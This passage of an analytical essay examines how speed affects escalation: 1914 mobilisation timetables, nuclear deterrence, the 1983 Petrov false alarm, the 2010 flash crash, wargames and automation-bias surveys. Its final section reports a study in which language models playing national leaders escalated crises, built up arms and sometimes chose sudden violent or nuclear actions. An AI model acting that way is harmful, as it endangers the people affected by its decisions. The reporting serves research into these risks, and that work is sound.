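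Germany was in more of a hurry than its neighbours because it expected to fight France and Russia together. Its Schlieffen Plan relied on mobilising faster than Russia, so that most of the army could go west, defeat France, and return before the Russians were ready. Russian preparations therefore threatened the plan even if Russia never attacked.

Suppose Germany needs 40 days to beat France and bring its troops back, and Russia needs 42 days to get its full army to the frontier. These figures are invented, but the German plan followed the same logic. If both start on the same day, Germany has two days to spare. If Russia quietly starts five days earlier, its army is ready three days before the Germans return. Germany loses another day for every day it negotiates while Russia prepares.

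Europeans also hurried because they believed that weapons favoured the attacker and that wars would be short, as Van Evera (1984) describes in *Cult of the Offensive*. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, expected a "brief storm". In Clausewitz's terms, they thought the defender's advantage was small or negative, so they saw little reason to wait. Four years of trench warfare proved them wrong, but their plans in 1914 followed from these beliefs.

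### The Kaiser's order of 1 August

The crisis began when a Bosnian Serb shot the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne on 28 June. Austria-Hungary, with German support, sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July and declared war five days later. Russia backed Serbia and ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. *The Kaiser's Order for German Mobilization* (1914), which Wilhelm II signed on 1 August, set 2 August as the first day of Germany's mobilisation.

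In a telegram that arrived the same afternoon, the German ambassador in London seemed to say that Britain would stay neutral if Germany did not attack France. Wilhelm was overjoyed. According to HistoryNet, he told Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, "We simply march the whole of our army to the east!" Moltke answered that "The deployment of millions cannot be improvised". He said the arrangements had taken a year to complete, and an army that abandoned them would arrive in the east as a disorganised mob without supplies. Wilhelm replied, "Your uncle would have given me a different answer". The uncle was the elder Moltke, who had wanted political advisers to fall silent at mobilisation.

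The rest of the evening gives less support to the view that the war plans had taken over, although the story is a favourite of people who hold it. Wilhelm insisted that the army stay out of Luxembourg until he heard from his cousin George V, whose telegram made clear there had been a misunderstanding. According to Historydraft's *Wrong Information*, he waited for that telegram before telling Moltke, "Now you can do what you want." In Barbara Tuchman's telling, one German company had already crossed the border and seized a railway station, and a second party had to drive after it to say there had been a mistake. Wilhelm did stop the opening move of the war for a few hours, and he let it go ahead because his political reason for stopping it had disappeared.

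Wilhelm could not switch to a war against Russia alone at such short notice. Germany had once had a plan for sending its main force east, but Moltke had cancelled it in 1913, as 1914-1918-Online's *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (2021) records. That decision, made without time pressure, meant that Germany could not fight Russia without also fighting France. Moltke may still have exaggerated the difficulty of changing course. General Hermann von Staabs, who ran the army's railway section in 1914, later wrote a book to show that he could have moved much of the army east within two weeks. *War Planning*, a comparative history, also describes the planning of the period as murky, with anxious and poorly informed people making last-minute reversals. But a ruler in a crisis has to rely on his experts, and Moltke told Wilhelm that the choice no longer existed.

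### Did the timetables decide?

Taylor (1969), in *War by Timetable*, wrote that the First World War was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". On this view, governments meant their mobilisations partly as threats, then found that their plans turned a threat into an invasion. This would be an early case of people losing control of decisions they had delegated in advance.

Herwig, in *The Marne, 1914*, flatly rejects this. He finds that no government mentioned an unalterable military timetable when deciding for war. That is useful evidence, but people do not always mention what they take for granted, and soldiers did talk about time. In a memorandum to the chancellor published as *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis* (1914), Moltke pressed for mobilisation against Russia and treated a two-front war as inevitable.

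The civilians' response to this advice is stronger evidence against Taylor than what they left unsaid, because they deliberately gave up time and ground when they were supposedly bound by the timetable. Bethmann's government waited for Russia to mobilise first so that the German public would see the war as defensive. The French president, Raymond Poincaré, kept his troops ten kilometres behind the frontier so that no accidental clash could make France look like the aggressor. 1914-1918-Online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* concludes that in the last days governments put political needs ahead of the military advantage of a sudden strike.

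Marc Trachtenberg, a historian and political scientist, makes the fullest reply to Taylor in his contribution to *New Light on 1914?* (2017), by Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues. He argues that leaders understood the danger and chose to accept it. On 24 and 25 July the Russian government decided on measures that would let it mobilise faster later. It tried to keep them secret, which it would hardly have done if it had thought them harmless. Everyone knew that Germany's plan depended on speed and that Germany might respond. On 30 July the French advised the Russians to say they were slowing their preparations while continuing them.

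The Germans also took a risk by supporting Austria-Hungary for weeks because they thought Russia was bluffing. Jarausch (2012), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, calls this policy Bethmann's calculated risk. When Bethmann learned on 29 July that Russia had ordered a partial mobilisation, he changed course. At three in the morning he telegraphed Vienna to demand that it accept negotiations, writing that "we must decline to let ourselves be dragged by Vienna" into a world war. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, was by then offering to get Austria-Hungary satisfaction from Serbia, and two days later he offered to press France and Russia to accept any reasonable German proposal. News of Russia's general mobilisation reached Berlin before the second offer could have any effect.

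Trachtenberg calls it "largely correct" that Russia's move cut short a political process that might have produced a settlement. But he adds that the process had started only because the military preparations frightened people into negotiating. Without the mobilisations, they would have had less reason to negotiate, even though they would have had more time. He thinks the Russians moved too fast militarily and the British too slowly politically, and that the crisis could easily have ended differently.

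This makes 1914 a mixed case. Leaders chose to take the risk in the last week of July, when they still had days to think, and by the thirtieth their choices had used up that time. Taylor describes the end of the crisis better than its beginning. Dale Copeland, who replies to Trachtenberg in the same forum, would go further and say that the order of the mobilisations hardly matters, because Germany preferred a continental war to any settlement it was likely to get. If Copeland is right, we can learn little about speed from 1914, since a slower crisis would probably have ended in the same war.

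### Nuclear weapons and the three conditions

Nuclear weapons come much closer than railways to meeting Clausewitz's three conditions for an extreme war, which were isolation, a single decision and a final result. A government can launch missiles without calling up reservists. It can destroy the enemy's population, factories and allies before they can contribute to the fighting. A state that has lost its cities may have nobody left to plan its recovery.

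Bernard Brodie, an American naval theorist, began to work through these consequences within days of Hiroshima. In a famous passage of his essay in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), reprinted in part in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb*, he wrote that the military establishment had so far existed mainly to win wars, but "From now on its chief purpose must be to avert them". He called it "pre-atomic thinking" to believe that a country could keep a modest army and expand it once war began, because it would have to fight with what it had on the first day. Clausewitz thought that forces arriving late gave a government a reason to hold something back. Brodie's argument implied that this reason no longer applied, because those forces would not arrive at all. *Bernard Brodie and the Bomb* (Zellen, 2015) follows his lifelong effort to reconcile Clausewitz with the new weapons.

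Yet Brodie did not think that the bomb met all the conditions. In passages that Krepon (2014) quotes, he wrote that it might deter direct aggression without preventing "the political crises out of which wars generally develop". A nuclear war would then grow out of earlier dealings between the two sides. He also saw no reason to assume that a well-prepared nation would surrender after the first blow. He was writing about a small number of bombs carried by aircraft. Hydrogen bombs and missiles later made survival after the first blow much less likely, but a nuclear war would still have a political history.

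Of Brodie's arguments, the one about retaliation bears most directly on speed. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had called the bomb a weapon of aggression and surprise. Brodie replied that if an aggressor had to fear retaliation, it would gain little by destroying its opponent's cities hours or even days before losing its own. Suppose a first strike destroys 95 per cent of an arsenal of 1,000 warheads. The remaining 50 could still destroy 50 of the attacker's cities, and striking an hour earlier would not save any of them. The victim therefore does not have to act quickly as long as it keeps some weapons safe. This restraint does not depend on a pause in the fighting. It would weaken if better sensors and coordination allowed a first strike to destroy 99.9 per cent of the arsenal, leaving a single warhead. This is why the possibility Payne raises, that AI could expose missile submarines,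 is more worrying than faster decisions alone.

Raymond Aron, a French sociologist and one of Clausewitz's most devoted readers, came to a similar position through politics. *Raymond Aron and nuclear war* explains that he agreed with Clausewitz that war and politics were closely connected, so a weapon that changed the meaning of war would also change politics. In 1948 he described the Cold War as a situation in which peace was impossible and war improbable. The two sides could not settle their quarrel, and war, the traditional means of settling it, had become too destructive to use. Clausewitz had supposed that fear of the enemy would drive each side towards the extreme, but Aron's formula implies that fear of the extreme can hold both sides back when they can see that it is close.

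### Why leaders drew back

President Eisenhower disagreed with Brodie. In 1955, during a crisis with China over offshore islands, he suggested that the United States could use nuclear weapons like "a bullet or anything else". In *Was There a Nuclear Revolution?*, Rovner contrasts the two men's views and finds that both were partly right.

American leaders did not settle for small arsenals or give up on defences against attack, as they would have if they had believed Brodie. They paid for more accurate warheads, and for better intelligence that might let them destroy enemy forces at the start of a war. Reciprocal action therefore continued in peacetime much as Clausewitz would have expected, but leaders behaved differently in crises. They were shocked when officers showed them the plans for using the weapons, and they repeatedly backed away from nuclear war, whatever their personalities or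 the kind of regime they led. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Rovner suggests that leaders may have doubted that nuclear weapons could achieve their aims, or may have been too frightened of the likely effects to try.

The difference between these reasons matters once machines are involved. Doubt about whether a nuclear strike serves any purpose is a political judgement that a cabinet can reach years ahead and write into standing orders, but fear works only if a person feels it at the moment of decision. Rovner's evidence does not show how much each reason contributed. Leaders of very different temperaments behaved alike, which suggests that the weapons themselves were the main reason for their behaviour, but all of these leaders were people who had at least some time to decide.

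Uncertainty about escalation probably helped deter leaders from using nuclear weapons. A review of the nuclear strategists in The New York Review of Books observes that nobody can prove that a first use would lead to general war, or come close to proving that it wouldn't. A leader therefore can't assume that a small strike carries only a small risk.

### The false alarm of September 1983

Deterrence of this kind restrains a government only while it believes no attack has begun. In the early hours of 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations were already very bad, since Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in the warning system's bunker near Moscow. A missile from the United States would take about half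 an hour to arrive, so his superiors would have only minutes to decide what to do after he reported.

Petrov told them that it was a false alarm. He later said that he had been far from certain. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles when it had more than a thousand. He also knew that the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it, and ground radars had detected nothing. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm.

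Some invented numbers show why his reasoning was sound. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given night is one in 100,000, and the system gives a false alarm one night in 1,000. An alarm is then about a hundred times more likely to be false than true. If only one real attack in a hundred would begin with so few missiles, while false alarms usually show only a few, the odds that it is false rise to about 10,000 to one. But if the same alarm comes in a week so tense that the chance of an attack on any given night is one in a hundred, those odds fall to about ten to one. An officer who follows the same reasoning then accepts a roughly 9 per cent chance that the missiles are real.

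Petrov's pause was useful because he had an idea of what the Americans would plausibly do, which the satellites had not measured. Clausewitz had counted on the same kind of knowledge to restrain real wars. In principle, engineers could have put Petrov's rule into the software by programming it to distrust any attack of fewer than, say, fifty missiles. But they would have had to think of the rule beforehand, and an enemy who learned of it could exploit it by launching just under that number.

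Petrov had no authority to launch anything. Had he reported a real attack, officers above him and then the Soviet leadership would still have had to believe it and order retaliation, and they might have asked the same questions he did. The episode therefore does not show that he alone prevented a nuclear war, though people often say he did. He used his few minutes to stop the alarm before it reached people who would have had even less time to question it.

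### Thirteen minutes in May 2010

The flash crash in financial markets on May 6, 2010, is the best-documented case of automated systems driving each other to an extreme, and Scharre took the idea of a flash war from it. Staff of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash and published their findings that September in what the CFTC lists as its *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report at length and adds an analysis of every trade in the market where the crash started.

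That market trades the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m., on a day when prices were already unsettled, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its program set the pace of sales at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

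Trading volume is a poor guide to how much selling a market can absorb. If other traders exchange 10,000 contracts in a minute, a program set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume sells about 900 in the next. If those traders then pass the same contracts quickly among themselves and volume reaches 30,000, the program sells about 2,700, although no new buyer has appeared. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, were among the first to buy what the fund was selling, but they do not hold much for long. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined net holdings of these firms and the other short-term intermediaries never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell.

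The number of waiting buy orders shows how quickly the market emptied. The figures come from the official report and from *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC official who worked on the report.

| Time | Event | Contracts that buyers were offering to take |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the day | Trading opens | About 100,000 |
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling | Under 50,000 |
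| 2:40 | Prices begin to plunge | About 15,000 |
| 2:45:28 | An automatic halt stops trading | About 1,000 |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and prices steady | |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its earlier price | |

Prices fell by about 5 per cent in five minutes. None of the main programs malfunctioned. The fund's program followed its instructions exactly, and Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders bought and sold in the same pattern as on the previous three days. Each program had presumably worked well enough on ordinary days, but nobody had tested them together.

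A safeguard in the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's trading system triggered the halt. The system stops all trades for five seconds when a chain of automatic sales threatens to push the price outside a set range, which was six index points for the E-mini. Traders can still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the market then reopens with an auction, as it does each morning. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause led to the recovery by giving traders the chance to supply the missing buy orders.

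The company was praising its own safeguard, so the claim needs checking, but the timing fits. The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 by 2:51, so it was selling more than twice as fast after the halt as before it, while the price was rising. If the halt worked, it must have done so by bringing back buyers rather than by stopping the seller. We can't know whether it did, because low prices might have attracted buyers a few seconds later anyway.

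Five seconds is too short for a committee to meet or for most people to understand what has happened. The restraint that probably ended the fall was automatic, with limits that engineers had set in advance. It is a practical example of the stable case in Richardson's model, where restraints speed up along with reactions.

Share prices of individual companies kept collapsing after the E-mini had started to recover, and over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. Procter & Gamble was down 23 per cent in one minute and 36 per cent in the next. Firms that would normally have bought told investigators they had withdrawn because they couldn't tell whether the prices on their screens were real or a fault in the data. Berman, who sat through the summer's interviews, found it hard to convey how alarmed the firms had been.

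Petrov had the same doubt about his screen, but with the opposite result. No missiles were launched after he declined to believe the alarm, whereas the traders who doubted the prices withdrew the buy orders that had been holding them up, which made the fall worse. The outcome depended on what the system did when nobody acted, as it does with a weapon that loses its radio link.

### Why a market is easier to stop than a war

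Two lessons of the flash crash apply fairly directly to war. Programs that work properly on their own can cause a disaster together, and people who distrust their instruments may react in ways that make it worse. Both problems result from the speed at which systems interact, whether they are used for trading or fighting.

The halt transfers much less well, because it depended on a common referee. All E-mini trading took place on one exchange, which could see every order and stop everyone at the same instant. The exchange favoured nobody, and no trader could refuse to obey. The share market had no such referee. Different exchanges and firms had their own pauses, which began at different times and followed different rules, and Berman compared the result to a stadium where half the crowd stands and half sits. Regulators responded by making the pauses uniform. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked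 May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that the rules they approved that June required every American exchange to stop trading a stock for five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) describes later rules for the whole market, which impose a 15-minute halt after a fall of 7 per cent and another at 13 per cent, and close trading for the day at 20 per cent.

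Two countries at war have no equivalent of an exchange that can pause them both. Each can program its own forces to pause, but a country that pauses alone may give the other side five seconds to act unopposed. Pausing alone can still be worthwhile. France did so with Poincaré's ten-kilometre withdrawal, judging that the political gain was worth the ground it gave up. A government might accept a similar disadvantage if the pause was short and its forces could survive being hit first. It would find this much harder to accept if it expected to lose all its forces in the first strike.

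Mistakes are also easier to correct in markets than in war. Exchanges cancelled many of the most absurd trades of 6 May, but the sinking of a ship cannot be reversed. A share that becomes too cheap attracts buyers, who push its price back up, and Procter & Gamble rose by more than 25 per cent in the five minutes after its low. A country that suddenly looks weak may instead attract a second attack. The crash was also easier to investigate than a military clash would be. The exchanges cooperated, and the SEC still took three months to gather and analyse the records of a single afternoon, mostly minute by minute. After a clash between two automated forces, each government would have only its own records and might have to decide by evening whether the other side had acted deliberately.

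### Judging from the crises on record

The flash crash proves that automated systems can escalate within minutes even when no one intends it and no program fails. Nobody could have been sure of this from theory. But the analogy can't be used to estimate how often two armies' systems would escalate this way. We would need many cases for that, chosen without regard to how they ended, and there aren't enough in history.

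Historians study 1914 because it ended in catastrophe. Robert Jervis, introducing the exchange between Trachtenberg and his critics, remarks that the debate about the war's causes would be very different if the war had ended quickly. The nuclear record is instead biased toward cases that ended well. We know about Petrov because the alarm did not lead to war, and we can read Rovner on leaders' restraint because all of those leaders drew back.

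Suppose there have been twenty nuclear crises and serious false alarms. The world would have had about a 12 per cent chance of getting through them all if each had a one-in-ten chance of ending in war, and about an 82 per cent chance if each had a one-in-a-hundred chance. The absence of war therefore seems to favour the lower risk by nearly seven to one. But a large enough nuclear war might have left no historians, in which case any historian looking back would find that no such war had happened, whatever the odds were. The true risk may therefore have been higher than the record suggests, though how far to discount the evidence is disputed.

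Comparing crises that involved the same technology but ended differently would be a better guide. The moderator of Cambridge Blog's panel *Beginning the Great War* (2014) points out that earlier Balkan crises had passed without a general war. Europe's armies depended on railways then too, which counts against the idea that timetables were enough to cause a war. A defender of Taylor could answer that Germany still had its plan for an eastern deployment in the crisis of late 1912, but Moltke had cancelled it by 1914. However, French and Russian policy had also hardened over that period, according to Trachtenberg, and a single pair of crises cannot separate the two explanations.

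## Wargames and surveys with human participants

Researchers can give several groups the same invented crisis and change one detail, such as whether an aircraft had a crew, to create the comparable cases that history lacks. Participants face no real danger, so their decisions are an uncertain guide to a real war, but differences between the groups can still be informative.

### RAND's thinking machines

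*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), published by the American research organisation RAND, describes an early wargame about machine speed. The game was set in a future where China dominated East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and everyone had AI and autonomous systems. Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed would make a conflict escalate at machine speed.

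Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation published a turn-by-turn account later that year. After China declared that it would impose its will on the region, the United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI adviser. This did little harm because the carrier was not modern enough to depend on the adviser. The American and Japanese fleets then held exercises with their missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched. China followed its AI's instructions and sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could see no point in this, and the blockade failed.

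China turned to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent uncrewed aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot them down. The American and Japanese players decided this was unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China fired missiles at both fleets, which took casualties and withdrew. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

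RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. Wong said that the machines escalated in ways people "didn't expect and couldn't manage". The moves in the Sasakawa account show the surprise more clearly than the effect of speed. The blockade puzzled the Americans because they couldn't guess what an AI was trying to achieve with it, and an extra day might not have helped them. People, not machines, decided to sink the submarine. RAND called its report exploratory, and a single game can't show what the same players would have done with slower systems.

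RAND also considered escalation less likely when people make the decisions and mostly machines are exposed to attack, and very likely when machines decide and people are exposed. The allies were close to the safer arrangement and China to the more dangerous one. But the allies' caution left them reacting while China chose when to escalate. Writers on hyperwar say this disadvantage will push governments to delegate decisions to machines.

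RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate. This matters because reciprocal action can calm a war only if each side notices when the other holds back.

### A drone or a crew of four

The effect of putting people at risk is easier to test than the effect of machine decisions. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly divided them into seven teams. Each team acted as an American planning cell advising a senior commander. A fictional country, Katunia, had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an American ally's territory, and the team had 30 minutes to recommend a response. The scenarios were otherwise identical, but four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and three that it was a plane whose crew of four had died.

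| What the team did | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crew lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned a mission to recover the wreckage or bodies | 1, "if easy" | 2 |
| Worried about unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Expressed a wish to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |

If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to strike anyway, the chance that all three would be in the crewed group would have been one in 35. Lin-Greenberg treats the games as qualitative evidence because there were so few, but he also surveyed 158 American military officers about a similar incident. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

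Players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator". They still worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks, so they proposed protests, fighter escorts and shows of force. In the other group, an army colonel said, "The gloves are off". One officer there was more hesitant and wanted to move forces into position first, then strike only if Katunia's behaviour did not change. Another wanted to destroy a whole company of missile launchers. The team overruled both and recommended hitting a single launcher.

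These results fit Clausewitz's view that people both restrain war and inflame it. Similar officers, given the same half hour to think, responded cautiously to the loss of a machine but were willing to risk escalation over four deaths.

Two real incidents show a similar contrast. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia took no visible action. When Turkey shot down a Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The incidents differed in more than whether the aircraft had a crew, which is why the controlled games are useful.

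The games provide little evidence about speed, because a pilot on the ground flies a Predator and every team had the same amount of time. No opposing team answered the players' moves, so Lin-Greenberg measured the first response to an incident rather than the exchange that might follow.

Lin-Greenberg found in a further wargame that drones may also tempt the other side to attack more often. Suppose losing a crewed aircraft has a 50 per cent chance of provoking a strike and losing a drone only 5 per cent. Losing fourteen drones would then carry about the same risk as losing one crewed aircraft. According to his later book, quoted in MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". In RAND's game, China escalated in several steps by attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft, until the allies responded by killing a crew. Lin-Greenberg likewise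 expects restraint to weaken as losses mount.

### Threats without a human decision

Governments might automate a weapon to make their threats more believable, as well as to gain speed. A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out would invite retaliation, so the target can hope that the leader who made it will hesitate. The strategist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to two drivers speeding towards each other. One driver can win by visibly throwing away his steering wheel, because then only the other can swerve.

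In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether handing the launch decision to a computer has the same effect. They surveyed 800 members of the British public in 2023, about 1,060 more in early 2024, and 117 Members of Parliament in October 2024. All of them read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft. They then read an explicit nuclear threat. In one version, humans kept control, and in the other, an AI system would launch automatically if it detected a NATO attack. Each member of the public read one version, while the MPs read both.

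In the first survey, people put the chance that Russia would carry out its threat 12.3 percentage points higher when the launch was automatic, and the chance of an accidental launch over 13 points higher. The share who strongly opposed defying Putin rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent. For the second survey, Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

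The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at nearly the same level with automation (39.1 per cent) as without it (38.5 per cent), but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. They did not test either explanation.

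If automated threats do work, they work because the people threatened hesitate. The government making the threat gives up its own ability to hesitate and relies on its opponent's. If two governments both did this, neither could back down, but the surveys covered only the case where one side automates. They also told participants that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would struggle to prove that its system was on, and might be tempted to bluff.

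The Soviet Union did not fully automate even its Dead Hand system. If the system's sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and it had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker.

An officer in that position might not hold back. Schwartz and Horowitz describe wargames that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues published in 2023, with officers, officials and academics as players. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups that could hack the rival's nuclear command system chose to launch a nuclear attack. These are high rates for a decision that no government has made since 1945.

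### Taking a machine's advice

A person using a decision-support system can hesitate only if he is willing to doubt the software. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists as one feared effect of AI that defence planners could rely on brittle recommendations from systems whose workings they can't see. Researchers can measure this danger, known as automation bias, directly by giving people bad advice and seeing whether they follow it.

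In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from an aircraft's shape whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they played ten more in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to look at each aircraft, with some of its features hidden. Once they answered, they usually received a recommendation, right or wrong at random, from a supposed teammate described as either an AI or a human analyst. They could then keep or change their answer.

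Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of changing was 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those who knew a little more, and 16 per cent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. About half the advice was correct, so changing an answer was not always a mistake.

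For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university, using only the easier rounds, where participants could work out the right answer from the picture. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it in an estimated 8.3 per cent of rounds and the civilians in 18.2 per cent.

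Those rates understate the influence of bad advice, because they include rounds in which the participant's first answer was already wrong and the AI gave the same answer. In the practice rounds, the civilians scored 52 per cent, barely better than guessing, and the cadets 77 per cent. If they did about as well in the easier rounds, the civilians gave up a correct answer after wrong advice about one time in three, and the cadets about one time in nine.

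Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that people dismiss good advice more often than they accept bad advice. This conclusion is doubtful because the rounds they counted seem to include some in which the AI agreed with the participant, who had no reason to change anything. They counted 1,592 rounds for the civilians, but the design should have produced only about 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice of any kind.

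Distrust of a machine can be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its identification. Five years earlier, Petrov's doubts about what his screen showed had helped to prevent a disaster. People kept in the decision can reject a machine's errors, but when frightened they may also reject correct information.

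Military training may explain why the cadets did better, but the comparison can't prove it. Only 45 per cent of invited cadets took part. The civilians answered in 2022, before chatbots became popular, and the cadets answered three years later. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but the groups could have differed in other ways.

Two features of the task probably made it easier to resist the AI's advice than it would be in a headquarters. Participants committed themselves to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer reviewing a list of targets often sees the software's choice first. The AI was also wrong about half the time. A review of earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more errors from over-relying on automation when it is consistently accurate. An officer who has seen 500 good recommendations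 in a row may look less carefully at the next one than a cadet who has seen five of mixed quality.

### Does AI wear away a commander's judgement?

Clausewitz used the French term *coup d'œil* for a commander's ability to see quickly what matters in a confused situation. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that officers develop this ability by making their own decisions, and will gradually lose it, or never acquire it, if they habitually accept an algorithm's decisions instead. They also argue that commanders who rely on similar AI systems will have the same blind spots, and that designers will build political choices into software where commanders can't see them.

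Brittain-Hale and Soldaat support the first part of this argument by writing that people in high-stakes settings accept automated recommendations between 60 and 80 per cent of the time, even when the recommendations are demonstrably wrong. At that rate, if a machine wrongly contradicted 100 people who had each reached the right answer, 60 to 80 of them would give in. By the rough estimate above, about 35 of 100 young civilians would do so, and 11 of 100 cadets. Their figure may be right for other tasks, but the aircraft experiments suggest that deference varies greatly with who the people are and how well they can do the job themselves.

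That variation partly supports their larger claim. If skill helps people resist bad advice, an army that let its officers' skills decline would make them more dependent on the machine. But in Kahn and colleagues' statistical model, practice scores did not predict who would follow wrong advice, so even the link between skill and resisting bad advice is unproven.

A survey that took the cadets a median of 12 minutes cannot show the decline itself. To find it, researchers would have to train some officers with AI and others without it for months or years, then take the AI away and compare their decisions. Horowitz and Kahn found that the people who know most about AI follow it least, which suggests that contact with the technology need not make officers defer to it. However, knowing how AI works is different from relying on it every day. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want academies to make officers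 record their reasoning, practise challenging the machine and keep a way of working without it. Those records could also provide some of the missing evidence.

### Hesitation without danger

People who remain involved in a decision seem to keep some of their hesitation. Lin-Greenberg's drone teams spent much of their half hour finding alternatives to a strike, and most people in the aircraft task stuck to their own answer. But players in a game face very little of the danger and responsibility that made Clausewitz's commanders hesitate.

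Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that low stakes might make players more willing to take risks than they would be in a real crisis. If so, the games understate human hesitation, and fewer of Schneider's groups would have launched a real nuclear attack. The games could also understate willingness to escalate, since four real deaths would cause more anger than four in a briefing paper. The absolute rates are therefore poor predictions. The difference between drone and crewed teams is more trustworthy because the players in both groups were equally safe, though real grief might make it larger.

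The safety of the experimental setting matters less in the aircraft task, which depends more on attention than on courage. A tired operator under fire might still rely on the machine more than a student at a desk would, or ignore it, as the crew of the Vincennes did.

None of these studies isolates the effect of time. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft and always came last. A direct test would present every team with the same shootdown and the same AI recommendation to strike, but give some teams thirty minutes to decide and others three.

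## Simulated crises run by language models

Researchers can also simulate a crisis without human players and let software make every decision. Most use large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which learns from vast amounts of text to produce more text. The researcher describes a crisis, lists the available actions and instructs the model to choose as a national leader would. Another program works out the consequences, and the model chooses again. The model does not get tired, run any risk or have to answer for the result.

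### Eight nations without people

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) started this line of work with *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. They simulated eight fictional nations, all controlled by the same model, over 14 turns that each represented a day. Each turn, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. They told the models that their choices would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation. They tested five models in three situations, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack, or no initial incident.

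To compare the runs, the researchers scored every action, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. Scores rose at the start with every model and did not fall significantly with any of them over the fortnight. Under every model, the nations built up their armed forces, although disarming would have made them more stable at home. In some runs the score jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted these jumps.

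The scores require careful interpretation. A high score can come from a few violent choices among many peaceful ones, because one nuclear strike cancels out 30 conciliatory acts. The nations also had conflicting goals from the start, even in the situation without an attack.

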